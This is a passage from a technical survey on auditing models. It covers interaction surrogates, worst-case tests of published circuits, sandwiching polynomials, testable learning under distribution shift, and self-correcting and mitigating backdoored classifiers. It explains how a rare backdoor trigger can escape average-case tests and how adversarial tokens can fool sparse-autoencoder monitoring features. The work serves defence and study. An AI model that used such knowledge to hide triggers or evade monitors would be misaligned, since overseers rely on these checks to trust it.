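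### Removing the words that seem to matter

Both studies include a second test that does measure the model's behavior near the full prompt. They use the surrogate to choose the r words whose removal should change the output most, delete those words from the real prompt, and measure how much the model's output changes relative to its value on the full prompt. When the surrogate has few terms, an integer program can find these words quickly.

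Kang and colleagues found that, on prompts with 32 to 63 words or sentences, SPEX did about as well on film reviews as methods that enumerate all pairs, and better than every alternative on the two sets of reading questions. On longer prompts, where methods that enumerate pairs cannot run, SPEX did better than methods that score words separately. The words that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than those a linear fit selected. With the same small number of queries, SPEX did better than the linear fit only on film reviews.

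Unlike R² alone, these results are evidence that the surrogates contain information about the prompt as the user wrote it, but they are only a partial answer. A surrogate can score well by finding words with a large effect, even if it predicts the size of that effect incorrectly. The test also compares methods with one another, not with the largest change possible. There are about 17 trillion ways to remove ten words from 100, and the test tries one per method. If every method misses the same interaction, none of their scores is lower for it.

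### Published circuits on their worst inputs

A circuit is a part of a neural network that its discoverers say performs a particular task. Like a truncated expansion, it keeps a small part of the whole and drops the rest, and it is usually judged by its average agreement with the original. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined the tail of the distribution behind that average for three published circuits.

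Two of the circuits come from GPT-2 small, an early language model. One predicts indirect objects, such as "Tiffany" after "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The other completes the end year in sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any number above 94 is acceptable. The third circuit, from a four-layer model, predicts which parameter comes next in the documentation of a Python function (the docstring).

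Running a circuit on its own requires a substitute for the rest of the network. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran the network on a second input of the same general form and used the resulting activity for everything outside the circuit. They compared the full model's next-word probabilities p with the circuit's probabilities q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over all words, which is zero when the two agree. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, giving a million pairs.

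In the original studies, the replacement input shared more with the main input. In the indirect-object task, for example, the two inputs had the same place and gift and differed only in the names. A second set of a million pairs per task followed those stricter rules.

| Circuit | Mean, any pairing | Maximum, any pairing | Mean, original pairing | Maximum, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
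| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The circuits do better with the original pairing, and their defenders could fairly call it the right test. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the proposed explanation of the indirect-object circuit does not depend on the place or the gift, so changing them should do no harm. Even with the original pairing, the gap between the mean and the worst case remains. For indirect objects, the mean falls by almost a factor of nine but the maximum by less than half, and the worst pair lies more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

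The inputs on which the circuits fail look ordinary. In the indirect-object task, six of the ten worst input pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and across the whole sample the circuit did especially badly on romantic objects. This suggests that something outside the circuit becomes active in romantic contexts, though the other four of the worst pairs involved a basketball. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one replacement input, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even when the main input had no such parameter. The greater-than circuit failed most when the main input had a late year such as 94 and the replacement had 01, but its top prediction still matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases.

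The absolute sizes of these divergences call for caution, because either the listed predictions or the listed divergences may contain an error. In two of the ten worst indirect-object pairs, the circuit and the model have the same top word, yet the reported divergence exceeds 13. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's top token has a probability of at least 1/50,257. When the model is almost sure of that word, the divergence should therefore be at most about 11.

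### What a sampled maximum establishes

A sampled maximum is only a lower bound on the true maximum, because a worse pair may exist outside the sample. If the measurements are right, at least one pair gives a divergence of 14.64 for the indirect-object circuit, so any claim that the circuit's divergence from the model is always smaller than that is false.

The sampled maximum limits how common worse pairs can be. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove bounds of this kind for percentiles. For example, if 1,000 independent samples are sorted in increasing order, the 995th value is at least as large as the true 99th percentile with about 93% confidence. They suggest conservatively counting their million pairs as 1,000 samples, because each input occurs in 1,000 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent. With 1,000 samples, one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of pairs exceed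 the sampled maximum. With a million independent pairs, that figure would fall to about three in a million. Estimating how often even rarer failures occur requires more than drawing samples.

The percentages also refer to one narrow distribution. The indirect-object inputs come from fixed templates with eight possible gifts, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect worse results on other objects. Their test is adversarial only in that it examines the worst inputs in a random sample. They did not optimize any input to make the circuit fail.

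### Worst-case tests since 2025

Several later works changed the prompts, searched for failures, or used proof instead of sampling. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for the indirect-object task on one style of prompt and tested them on others. The faithfulness score is meant to measure how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers. A GPT-2 circuit with 5% of the network's connections, found on sentences with two people, scored 0.07 on that kind of sentence, −0.41 when the sentences contained filler text, and −0.62 when they mentioned three people. Because the first score was already low, the results reflect the method used to find the circuit at that size as much as the change of prompt.

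The score is unreliable outside artificial tasks. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that it becomes unstable on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and proposes a replacement. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proves that the discovered circuit stays the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it, but that circuit could still produce a different output from the model on a rare input.

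Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched directly for bad inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a short list of active features, ideally ones a person can name. Li and colleagues changed or added a single token (a word or part of a word) in the input of a Gemma or Llama model. In most scenarios, they could alter the features substantially while hardly changing the model's own activity. They conclude that such features may be unsuitable for monitoring a model unless someone makes them more robust.

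This affects any auditor who wants to use features as the variables in a short list. Even if the list correctly describes the output for every combination of features, it could still mislead on an input where the autoencoder produces the wrong features. Li and colleagues tested features but not interactions. Neither SPEX nor ProxySPEX includes a comparable search for the prompt or mask where its surrogate is most wrong.

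Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proof instead of sampling to check whether a circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a small region around each of a set of images. They join the circuit and the network at a shared input and run a verifier, a program that can prove bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region. Starting from the full network, they try removing one component at a time and keep a removal only if the verifier proves that the tolerance still holds. For comparison, they also run the same procedure with a check on sampled inputs.

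| Images | Sampling-based circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampling | Average size, proof | Average time, sampling | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

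All the circuits built with the verifier matched the network throughout the chosen regions, by construction, but the guarantee doesn't extend beyond those regions. The networks were small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. The verified circuits had on average between one and three more components than those checked only on samples, so small circuits that matched the network throughout the region existed. Sampling was not enough to distinguish them from circuits that failed between the samples.

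## Polynomials that bound a function at every input

Hadad and colleagues replaced sampling with proof for small image classifiers. An older method for functions of yes/no variables uses low-degree polynomials to make claims about every input. Unlike the truncated expansion, which only has to be close to the function on average, these polynomials must stay close to it at every input, or never fall below it. They usually need a higher degree, but they can bound how often a rare event happens after the inputs change.

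### Small error at every input

Let t(x) be the indicator of the 20-bit trigger, which is the AND of the 20 bits. The constant 0 approximates t with a mean squared error of 2^(−20) over uniform inputs, but its error is 1 when all 20 bits are 1. The approximate degree of a function is the lowest degree of a polynomial that is within 1/3 of the function at every input. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved in 1992 that the approximate degree of the AND of n bits grows like √n.

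The proof turns a polynomial in n bits into a polynomial in one variable. Suppose p has degree d and pointwise error at most 1/3, and average p over all reorderings of the bits. The average is a polynomial q(j) of degree at most d, where j is the number of bits that equal 1. q(j) lies between −1/3 and 1/3 for j = 0, …, n − 1, and is at least 2/3 at j = n. So q rises by at least 1/3 between j = n − 1 and j = n, and its steepest slope M is at least 1/3.

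By an inequality of Andrey Markov, if the values of a degree-d polynomial on an interval of length n span a range of height h, its slope there is at most d²h/n. At whole numbers, q stays between −1/3 and 4/3. Between whole numbers, where its slope is at most M, q can go outside this range by at most M/2 in either direction, so h is at most 5/3 + M. Then M ≤ d²(5/3 + M)/n, and since M is at least 1/3, d² is at least n/6.

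Chebyshev polynomials nearly match this bound. They stay between −1 and 1 on an interval and then rise as fast as their degree allows. With them, degree 3 is enough for 20 bits, degree 7 for 100 bits and degree 66 for 10,000.

If a polynomial is within 1/3 of t at every input, rounding its value to 0 or 1 gives t exactly, so it can be used to recognize the trigger. But the polynomial can be off by 1/3 on ordinary inputs too, so its average under a new distribution determines the trigger's probability only to within 1/3, which is not precise enough to show that the trigger is rare.

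### One polynomial above and one below

Sandwiching polynomials avoid this problem by being accurate on average and on the correct side of the function everywhere. A pair of polynomials l and u of degree at most k sandwiches f if

l(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ u(x) at every input x,

and the average gap E[u(x) − l(x)] under the reference distribution is small. On rare inputs u may lie far above f, but it may never dip below.

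For the trigger t, take l = 0 and let u be the AND of the first 10 bits, which is the product of (1 + xᵢ)/2 for i = 1, …, 10. If all 20 bits equal 1, then the first 10 do too, so u is never below t. The polynomial u has degree 10 and average 2^(−10).

This pair gives a bound for many distributions at once. In a k-wise independent distribution, any k of the variables are uniform and independent, though all of them together need not be. For example, if 19 bits are chosen at random and the 20th is set to their product, any 19 of the 20 bits are uniform and independent, but the product of all 20 is always 1.

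Under a k-wise independent distribution, every parity of between 1 and k variables averages to zero, as it does under the uniform distribution. A polynomial of degree at most k therefore has the same average under both. So for any 10-wise independent distribution Q,

Pr_Q[trigger] ≤ E_Q[u] = 2^(−10),

which is less than one in a thousand. Density-ratio bounds cannot give this result, because a 10-wise independent distribution on many bits may produce only a tiny fraction of all inputs.

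Another polynomial of the same degree gives a tighter bound. It is the square of the mean of the 21,700 parities of at most five trigger bits. This square is never negative and equals 1 at the trigger, so it is at least t at every input. By Parseval's identity, its average over uniformly random inputs is 1/21,700. The trigger therefore has probability at most 1/21,700 under any 10-wise independent distribution.

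### An equally rare event with no useful bound

These bounds do not follow from L2 concentration alone. Suppose 220 bits are divided into 20 blocks of 11, and let A be the event that every block contains an even number of −1s. Each block has an even number with probability ½, so A has probability 2^(−20), the same as the trigger. The constant 0 therefore approximates the indicators of both events with the same L2 error, 2^(−20).

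Let Q be the uniform distribution on A. To draw from it, choose 10 bits of each block at random and set the 11th so that the product of the block is 1. No set of 10 bits contains a whole block, so any 10 of the 220 bits are uniform and independent, which makes Q 10-wise independent. But A always occurs under Q, so an approximation with an L2 error of less than one in a million is now wrong on every input drawn from Q.

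A therefore has no useful upper polynomial of degree 10. Any such polynomial is at least 1 on all of A, so its average under Q is at least 1. Its uniform average equals its average under Q, so it gives no better bound than the constant 1.

In coding theory, A is a linear code, meaning that the bit-by-bit product of any two members is also a member. *Poly-logarithmic independence fools bounded-depth boolean circuits* gives the general recipe for such distributions. It starts with a linear code in which any two words differ in more than k places. Each word serves as a parity check, and the distribution is uniform over the inputs that pass every check.

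The trigger and A have the same probability, and approximating either by a constant gives the same L2 error. But low-degree averages limit how common the trigger can become without limiting how common A can become. An auditor needs information about the function's structure to know which case applies.

### How researchers found the bounds for shallow circuits

This gap between average error and sandwiching kept computer scientists from proving a 1990 conjecture for almost two decades. Linial and Nisan had conjectured that a function computed by a small circuit of constant depth has nearly the same average under every k-wise independent distribution as under the uniform one, even when k is quite small. They cared because a program needs only about k·log n truly random bits to generate n k-wise independent ones, which could then replace true randomness in these computations.

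The L2 theorem of Linial, Mansour and Nisan for these circuits dates from about the same time, but the example of the code shows that it does not settle the conjecture. Aaronson (2011) writes in *A Counterexample to the Generalized Linial-Nisan Conjecture* that there was almost no progress for seventeen years.

Louay Bazzi then proved the conjecture for depth-2 circuits, using an equivalence between the conjecture and sandwiching. *A simple proof of Bazzi's theorem* (Razborov, 2008) gives a much shorter proof that uses the same equivalence. The largest average that f can have under a k-wise independent distribution is the optimum of a linear program, because the unknowns are the probabilities of the 2^n inputs and all the conditions on them are linear. By linear programming duality, this optimum equals the smallest uniform average of any degree-k polynomial that lies on or above f everywhere.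 So if the conjecture holds for a function, sandwiching polynomials for it exist.

*Poly-logarithmic independence fools AC0 circuits* (Braverman, 2009) proved the conjecture for every constant depth by combining the L2 approximation with a second kind of approximation. *On Polynomial Approximations to AC0* (Harsha and Srinivasan, 2018) describes the second kind as a randomly chosen polynomial that gives exactly the right value at each input with high probability. Braverman's version comes with a second shallow circuit E that marks possible errors. The polynomial P equals the original circuit F wherever E(x) = 0. P can be wrong by an enormous amount where E(x) = 1, but there are few such inputs.

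In outline, with outputs written as 0 and 1, the construction of the lower polynomial runs as follows:

1. Let F′ output 1 wherever F or E does. It differs from F only on the few inputs where E outputs 1.
2. Since E is itself a shallow circuit, the L2 theorem supplies a low-degree polynomial Ẽ that is very close to E on average. Let g = P·(1 − Ẽ). Where E outputs 1, the factor 1 − Ẽ is usually close to zero and suppresses P's large errors.
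3. Where F′ is 0, both F and E are 0, so P is exactly 0 and g is too.
4. Let l = 1 − (1 − g)². It never exceeds 1, and it equals 0 wherever F′ does, so l ≤ F′ at every input. The average gap is at most the L2 error between g and F′.

One can choose P and E so that E rarely outputs 1 under either the uniform or the k-wise independent distribution. Replacing F with F′ therefore has little effect under either. Applying the same construction to the negation of F gives the upper bound.

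The third step needs g to be exactly zero on a whole set of inputs, which an average error bound cannot guarantee. The probabilistic polynomial provides these exact zeros, and the L2 theorem keeps the polynomial's mistakes from dominating the average. Both results depend on F being a shallow circuit.

Aaronson's statement of the theorem requires k = (log(S/ε))^(7d²) to guarantee that the average of a circuit of size S and depth d changes by at most ε. The event A can be computed by an AND of 20,480 clauses, each of which rules out one odd pattern in one block. For a depth-2 circuit of that size and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a k above 10^30, which is far more than the number of input bits and too large to be useful in practice. Harsha and Srinivasan reduced the requirement to (log S)^(O(d))·log(1/ε), where O(d) is some constant times d. An example by Yishay Mansour, similar to A, shows that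 about (log S)^(d−1)·log(1/ε) is necessary.

The low-degree averages must also match very closely. Aaronson conjectured in *BQP and the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2009) that approximate k-wise independence would be enough, but he later disproved this. In his counterexample, the input is a list of about M·ln M numbers between 1 and M, written in bits, and the function outputs yes if every number in that range appears. For a random list, the answer is yes about 37% of the time. Choosing one number at random and replacing each of its occurrences with another random number makes the answer always no, but changes the probability of any particular setting of k bits by only a small factor.

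How closely the averages must match depends on the coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials. The AND of 10 bits is an easy case, because its 1,024 coefficients are all 1/1,024 and add up to 1. If every average that should be zero is within Δ of zero, the trigger's probability is at most 2^(−10) + Δ. For Aaronson's function, any low-degree approximation needs large positive and negative terms that cancel, and small errors in the averages can keep them from cancelling.

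### Testing new inputs before predicting

In practice, new inputs are not guaranteed to be k-wise independent, but one can test whether they are. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) turned this idea into a learning method in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. The learner has labeled examples from a reference distribution P and unlabeled inputs from a new distribution Q, and it may reject the whole set of new inputs. If it accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have error at most ε on Q. If Q equals P, the learner must accept with high probability.

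This is useful when labels are hard to get. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic rule still works on this year's patients would need new diagnoses to count the rule's errors directly. An auditor who only wants to compare a model with a short list of terms can run both on the new inputs and count disagreements without any labels.

The algorithm is short:

1. Compute the average of every product of up to 2k variables over the new inputs, and reject if any differs from its value under P by more than a tolerance Δ.
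2. Otherwise, fit the best degree-k polynomial p to the labeled examples by least squares, and predict the sign of p.

The algorithm runs in time n^(O(k)) and works if the correct rule f has sandwiching polynomials l and u of degree k whose average squared gap under P is small.

The proof depends on a transfer lemma. Let p₁ and p₂ be polynomials of degree at most k with coefficients of size at most B. The square of their difference is itself a polynomial, of degree at most 2k, so its average is a weighted sum of the averages that the test has checked. There are at most n^(2k) terms, each with a coefficient of at most B²n^(2k), so

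|E_Q[(p₁ − p₂)²] − E_P[(p₁ − p₂)²]| ≤ B²·n^(4k)·Δ.

If Δ is small enough, two low-degree polynomials that are close under P are also close under Q.

The correct rule f is not a low-degree polynomial, so the lemma does not apply to f − p directly. The sandwich solves this. At every input, f − l is at most u − l. If we measure distance by the root-mean-square difference under Q, then

distance(f, p) ≤ distance(f, l) + distance(l, p) ≤ distance(u, l) + distance(l, p).

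Both distances on the right are between polynomials, so by the lemma they are small under Q if they are small under P. Under P, u and l are close by assumption, and p is close to l because both are close to f. So p is also close to f under Q, and its sign is rarely wrong there by the sign-rounding bound.

An ordinary L2 approximation of f could not replace l because nothing would limit its distance from f under Q, as with the code A.

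For decision trees, sandwiching needs only a slightly higher degree than L2 concentration. Cutting off a tree with s leaves after k questions gives an upper bound u and a lower bound l. Where the cut removed something, u is 1 and l is −1, and elsewhere both equal the tree's output. An input reaches a cut with probability at most s·2^(−k), so the average squared gap between u and l is at most 4s·2^(−k). For 1,000 leaves and an average squared gap of 0.001, degree 22 is enough, while concentration needs about 20. The 20-bit trigger is also a decision tree, and cutting it off after 10 questions produces the AND of its first 10 bits.

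The tolerance is hard to meet in practice. With 100 variables and degree 3, the factor n^(4k) is 10^24. A more careful calculation is possible when P is uniform on bits. A difference of two degree-3 polynomials then has N = 166,751 coefficients, and its average squared value changes by at most a factor of 1 + NΔ. A tolerance of 1/N, about six in a million, therefore keeps that value from more than doubling. Achieving this precision for all of the roughly 1.27 billion parities of up to six variables still takes about a trillion new inputs.

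### Why the gap was squared, and how later work avoided it

The original definition of sandwiching puts an L1 condition on the gap by limiting its average, E[u − l]. Klivans and colleagues needed the stricter L2 condition, a small average of (u − l)². Their lemma relies on the square of a polynomial also being a polynomial, which lets matching averages control squared differences. They don't control absolute differences, because the absolute value of a polynomial usually isn't a polynomial. An L1 sandwich still guarantees that some low-degree polynomial fits f well on the new inputs, but a learner without new labels cannot tell which one.

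Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues showed in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) that L1 sandwiching is enough if the test also uses the classifier. They first train a classifier h by any method. The test then compares the averages of the low-degree products under P and Q, as before, and does the same for h(x) times each product.

Their proof needs no squares. The probability that f and h disagree is (1 − E[f·h])/2. Since h is always ±1 and f lies between l and u,

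f·h ≥ u·h − (u − l)

at every input. The averages of both terms on the right are weighted sums of quantities that the test has compared, so they are nearly the same under Q as under P. The disagreement between f and h can then grow by at most about the average gap between u and l.

For formulas of size s and constant depth, the exponent in the running time fell from about √s to a power of log s. Only the correct rule f needs sandwiching polynomials, so the classifier h can be a large neural network whose structure nobody understands. The test needs the network's outputs on new inputs but no new labels.

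Neither test can detect a change in the correct labels. Klivans and colleagues prove this with two cases. In the first, the new inputs and their labels follow the old distribution. The second is the same except that every new label is flipped. A learner without new labels receives identical data in both cases, so it must accept in both, and it does badly in one. The general guarantees therefore include λ, the smallest sum of old and new error that any single rule in the class can achieve. The original algorithm has error at most 32λ + ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduce this bound to λ + ε plus the lowest error that a rule in the class can achieve on the old data.

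### Abstaining on single inputs

The first tests could reject a whole batch even when only a tiny fraction of its inputs had changed, which is a harsh response. Goldwasser and co-workers had introduced an alternative in 2020, called PQ learning after the old distribution P and the new distribution Q. The classifier may abstain on individual inputs. It gives a wrong answer on Q with probability at most ε, and it abstains on P with probability at most ε. Its probability of abstaining on Q is therefore at most ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event.

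The early algorithms relied on subroutines that nobody knows how to run efficiently. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proved that PQ learning for arbitrary distributions is equivalent to reliable learning, in which the label noise is one-sided. Reliable learning appears to be hard even for halfspaces.

In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) made progress by assuming that P is a known distribution, such as the uniform or Gaussian one. They require that for every polynomial p of degree k, the average of p² under Q is at most a fixed multiple of its average under P, rather than comparing averages one by one. If some p violates this, the violation must come from a few inputs where p² is very large. The algorithm finds such a p with a calculation on the matrix of averages, discards the region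 where p² is largest, and repeats. They prove that almost everything it discards did not come from P.

For example, with the 20-bit trigger, let p be the sum of the 21,700 parities of up to five trigger bits. Under uniform inputs the average of p² is 21,700, but at the trigger p² is 21,700², about 471 million. If the trigger makes up 1% of the new inputs, the average of p² rises to more than 200 times its normal value, and the algorithm can find the trigger and abstain on it. If the trigger makes up only one in a million, the average rises by about 2%, too little to notice.

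This condition is also easier to check than the individual averages. In the earlier example with 100 variables and degree 3, about seven million inputs drawn from the uniform distribution are enough to keep the average of p² below twice its normal value for every p at once, with 99% probability. The entry-by-entry test needs a trillion. With 1,000 variables and degree 5, however, the matrix would have more than eight trillion rows.

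Goel and colleagues obtain a running time of n^(O(log(s/ε))) for decision trees with s leaves, where ε is the error. For halfspaces, the exponent is about 1/ε⁴, or 10,000 when the error is 10%. They also give a version of the batch test that tolerates a moderate shift.

### Easy to learn, hard to certify

Some functions are much easier to learn on average than to certify after a distribution shift. A function is monotone if changing an input bit from −1 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to −1. Under the uniform distribution on n bits, monotone functions have almost all their Fourier weight below a degree of order √n, so the low-degree algorithm learns them in about 2^(√n) time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Klivans and colleagues prove that testable learning of monotone functions with distribution shift needs at least 2^(0.04n) training examples or 2^(0.04n) new inputs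 when n is large. For 10,000 bits, the exponent is about 100 for average-case learning and 400 for testable learning.

To see why, suppose the new inputs come from a small random set R of 2^(0.1n) points. A sample of far fewer than 2^(0.05n) inputs from R will almost never contain the same one twice. It then looks like a sample from the whole cube, so the learner has to accept it. Monotonicity relates a function's values at two inputs only if one input has a 1 wherever the other does, which for random inputs has probability about 2·(3/4)^n. For large n, then, very likely no point of R is related in this way to another point of R or to a training example. In that case a monotone function can take any values on R and still match every training label, so the training data give no information about the correct answers on R.

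R is so small that errors on it hardly affect the average error under uniform inputs, so the ordinary learner can ignore it. The result also implies that some monotone functions need sandwiching polynomials of degree at least on the order of n/log n, since a lower degree would make the moment test faster than the lower bound allows. A function can therefore have L2 concentration at degree √n and still need sandwiching polynomials whose degree is within a logarithmic factor of n, the maximum possible.

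### Functions of a few halfspaces

Better constructions have lowered the degree for some classes. In *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026) study functions of real inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The table gives degree bounds for a fixed gap of 0.1, omitting logarithmic factors.

| Type of function | 2026 bound | Earlier bound |
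|---|---|---|
| Intersection of k halfspaces | k³ | k⁶ |
| Any function of k halfspaces | k⁵ | exponential in k |
| Convex set in k dimensions | k⁵ | none |

The new construction works with the whole function at once, whereas earlier ones approximated each halfspace separately and combined the results according to the function's decision tree, which can have exponentially many leaves. It assumes that inputs rarely fall close to the boundary between the function's two values. This allows it to replace the jump at the boundary with a gradual slope, placed entirely on one side so that the smoothed function never falls below the original. A classical theorem provides a polynomial close to the smoothed function inside a large ball. Outside the ball, that polynomial might fall below the original function, so the construction adds a second polynomial that is tiny near the center and outgrows the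 first farther out.

A neural network whose first layer has k on/off units is a function of k halfspaces, whatever the later layers do. But with 1,000 such units, k⁵ is 10^15. The degree bound also grows quickly as the gap shrinks. Under Gaussian inputs, it is proportional to 1/ε⁴, where ε is the average gap, so shrinking the gap from one in ten to one in a million multiplies the bound by 10^20. These are upper bounds, and the true degrees may be much lower, but for now the bounds do not help with very rare events. For decision trees and shallow circuits, the degree grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

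It is also unknown whether L1 sandwiching is enough for a classifier that abstains on individual inputs. All existing proofs use the L2 version, which the 2026 construction also provides.

The theorems apply to function classes that people can describe in advance, and mostly to uniform or Gaussian training inputs. Text fits neither distribution, and nobody has shown that a small decision tree or a function of a few halfspaces gives the correct answers to the questions people ask a language model.

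Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee for the new inputs again bounds only the average error. Suppose a batch of a million inputs contains the 20-bit trigger once. That input changes the average of any parity by at most two millionths. A test can accept the batch, and the classifier can answer wrongly on the trigger, without violating a guarantee that allows an error rate of one in a million.

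## Correcting a model's answer with random queries

Self-correction computes the answer at one input from a program's answers at random inputs, so that correct answers outvote rare errors. It can therefore give the right answer even at a trigger too rare for tests based on averages to detect. It works only if a known rule relates the correct answers at different inputs.

### Splitting one question into random ones

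Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits, and gets a random 15% of questions wrong. If 417 + 805 is one of those questions, the program gives a wrong answer every time it is asked directly. Instead, we can draw a random number u, say 350, and have the program calculate three results: 417 + 350 (767), 805 − 350 (455) and 767 + 455 (222, modulo 1,000). Because u cancels out, the last answer is correct if the program gets all three right, which happens about 61% of the time (0.85³). After 501 repetitions with fresh values of u, the chance that a majority vote is wrong is typically below one in 100,000.

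*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses modular addition to introduce a defense against backdoors. The example relies on the errors being scattered. If an attacker made every sum whose first number is 417 come out one too large, only one sum in a thousand would be wrong, but nearly every run would return the wrong answer, 223, and so would the majority vote.

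Parities don't have this weakness. Suppose the correct function is a parity χ_S whose set S we don't know, and a program P computes it with errors on any 15% of inputs, chosen by an attacker. For a random input r, let x∘r be the input whose bits are the products xᵢrᵢ. Then

χ_S(x) = χ_S(x∘r) · χ_S(r).

Both r and x∘r are uniformly random, whatever x is. Each query therefore returns a wrong answer with probability at most 15%, so P(x∘r)·P(r) is correct at least 70% of the time. The majority answer over 101 runs is wrong with probability below one in 5,000, for every x and every placement of the errors.

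Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed this method, presenting it first in 1990 and then in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1994). They paired each corrector with a tester that first checks the program, as Warmbrand explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003). *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) traces the underlying property, random self-reducibility, to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's work on encryption. They used it instead to show that a problem with some hard instances is also hard on average if an attack that works on random instances can be turned into one that works on every instance.

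### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and her co-authors imagine a tax agency that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The vendor has secretly built the model to approve any return with a certain small change, such as a particular way of writing the address. The agency may have no practical way to detect this backdoor.

Kaneko argues that an effective defense must recover the trigger condition itself, because an attacker can get around a block on known triggers by generating new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues try to remove any backdoor without knowing whether one exists. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

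Their defense is a program called a mitigator. It can query the suspect model on inputs of its choice, and it can draw random inputs with true labels. For each true distribution of inputs and labels, the defender fixes in advance a "canonical" distribution of clean models, such as the models that an honest training procedure would produce. The mitigator is secure if, for every suspect model with average error at most ε₀, two things hold:

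- Its output has almost exactly the canonical distribution. In the strongest version, no event's probability differs by more than a negligible amount.
- Its output has average error at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

A vendor can choose any model with error at most ε₀, including one with a backdoor, but the choice has almost no effect on the model that the agency ends up using. The definition guarantees only that the vendor could not influence the label at each input, not that every label is correct.

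The method requires that the suspect model be accurate on average and that the true labels have a suitable structure. The defender can check the first condition on random labeled examples but usually has to assume the second. The second condition doesn't depend on the vendor, who controls the model but not which tax returns are fraudulent. In the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chose the original function and the trigger was random. Here the attacker may choose the input but doesn't choose the true labels.

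Anyone with enough labeled data could discard the suspect model and train a new one, so a mitigator is useful only if it uses fewer resources than training from scratch.

### Finding the large coefficients

The global method replaces the entire model. It assumes that inputs are uniform on {−1,1}^n and that the true labels are close to a τ-heavy function, one whose nonzero Fourier coefficients all have absolute value at least τ. A ±1-valued τ-heavy function has at most 1/τ² nonzero coefficients.

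To find them among 2^n candidates, the mitigator uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Divide the sets of variables into two groups, those that contain x₁ and those that do not.
2. Estimate the total weight of each group, and discard any group too light to contain a large coefficient.
3. Split each remaining group according to whether its sets contain x₂, and continue through all n variables. The groups left at the end are single sets.

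The weights come from pairs of queries. Suppose a group consists of the sets whose members among the first k variables are exactly J. Query f at two inputs (y, z) and (y′, z) that share their last n − k bits z but have independent first parts y and y′. The average of

f(y, z) · f(y′, z) · χ_J(y) · χ_J(y′)

is the weight of the group. This is because, for a fixed z, averaging f(y, z)χ_J(y) over y leaves only the terms in the group, and by Parseval's identity the average square of what remains is their weight. The total weight is at most 1, so only a limited number of groups survive each round, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in n and 1/τ. Random examples can't replace the queries, because two random inputs hardly ever share a long string of final bits.

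Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot change the resulting list. Let h be the τ-heavy function, and suppose that both h and the suspect model have an average squared error of at most (τ/6)² against the true labels. The root-mean-square distance between them is then at most τ/3, so by Parseval's identity their corresponding coefficients differ by at most τ/3. The model's coefficient is therefore at least 2τ/3 in size wherever h's is nonzero, and at most τ/3 wherever h's is zero. The algorithm can separate these cases, so with very high probability it returns exactly the terms of h.

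The mitigator then estimates the coefficients on the list from fresh, correctly labeled examples and adds up the terms. The list is the only thing it takes from the suspect model, and any sufficiently accurate model would have produced the same list.

For example, suppose the correct answer is the majority of the first three of 100 bits, and the suspect model gives the opposite answer whenever 20 other bits all equal 1. The majority function has four nonzero coefficients, all of size ½. The backdoor changes each coefficient by at most two millionths, so the algorithm still returns x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₁x₂x₃. If every estimated coefficient is within ¼ of its true value, the sum of these four terms, weighted by their estimated coefficients, has the correct sign at every input, including those that trigger the backdoor. With 500 labeled examples, the probability that any estimate is off by more than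 ¼ is below two in a million.

For yes/no labels, the theorem allows the suspect model an error rate of up to (τ/12)². This limit is one in 576 in the majority example, but it is stricter for more complicated functions. A ±1-valued function of degree d is 2^(1−d)-heavy. With 1,024 bits and degree 10, τ is 1/512, so the suspect model may be wrong on at most one input in 38 million. In return, the defender doesn't have to estimate every coefficient of degree at most 10, of which there are more than 3 × 10^23. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn even functions of log₂ n unknown bits from random examples alone.

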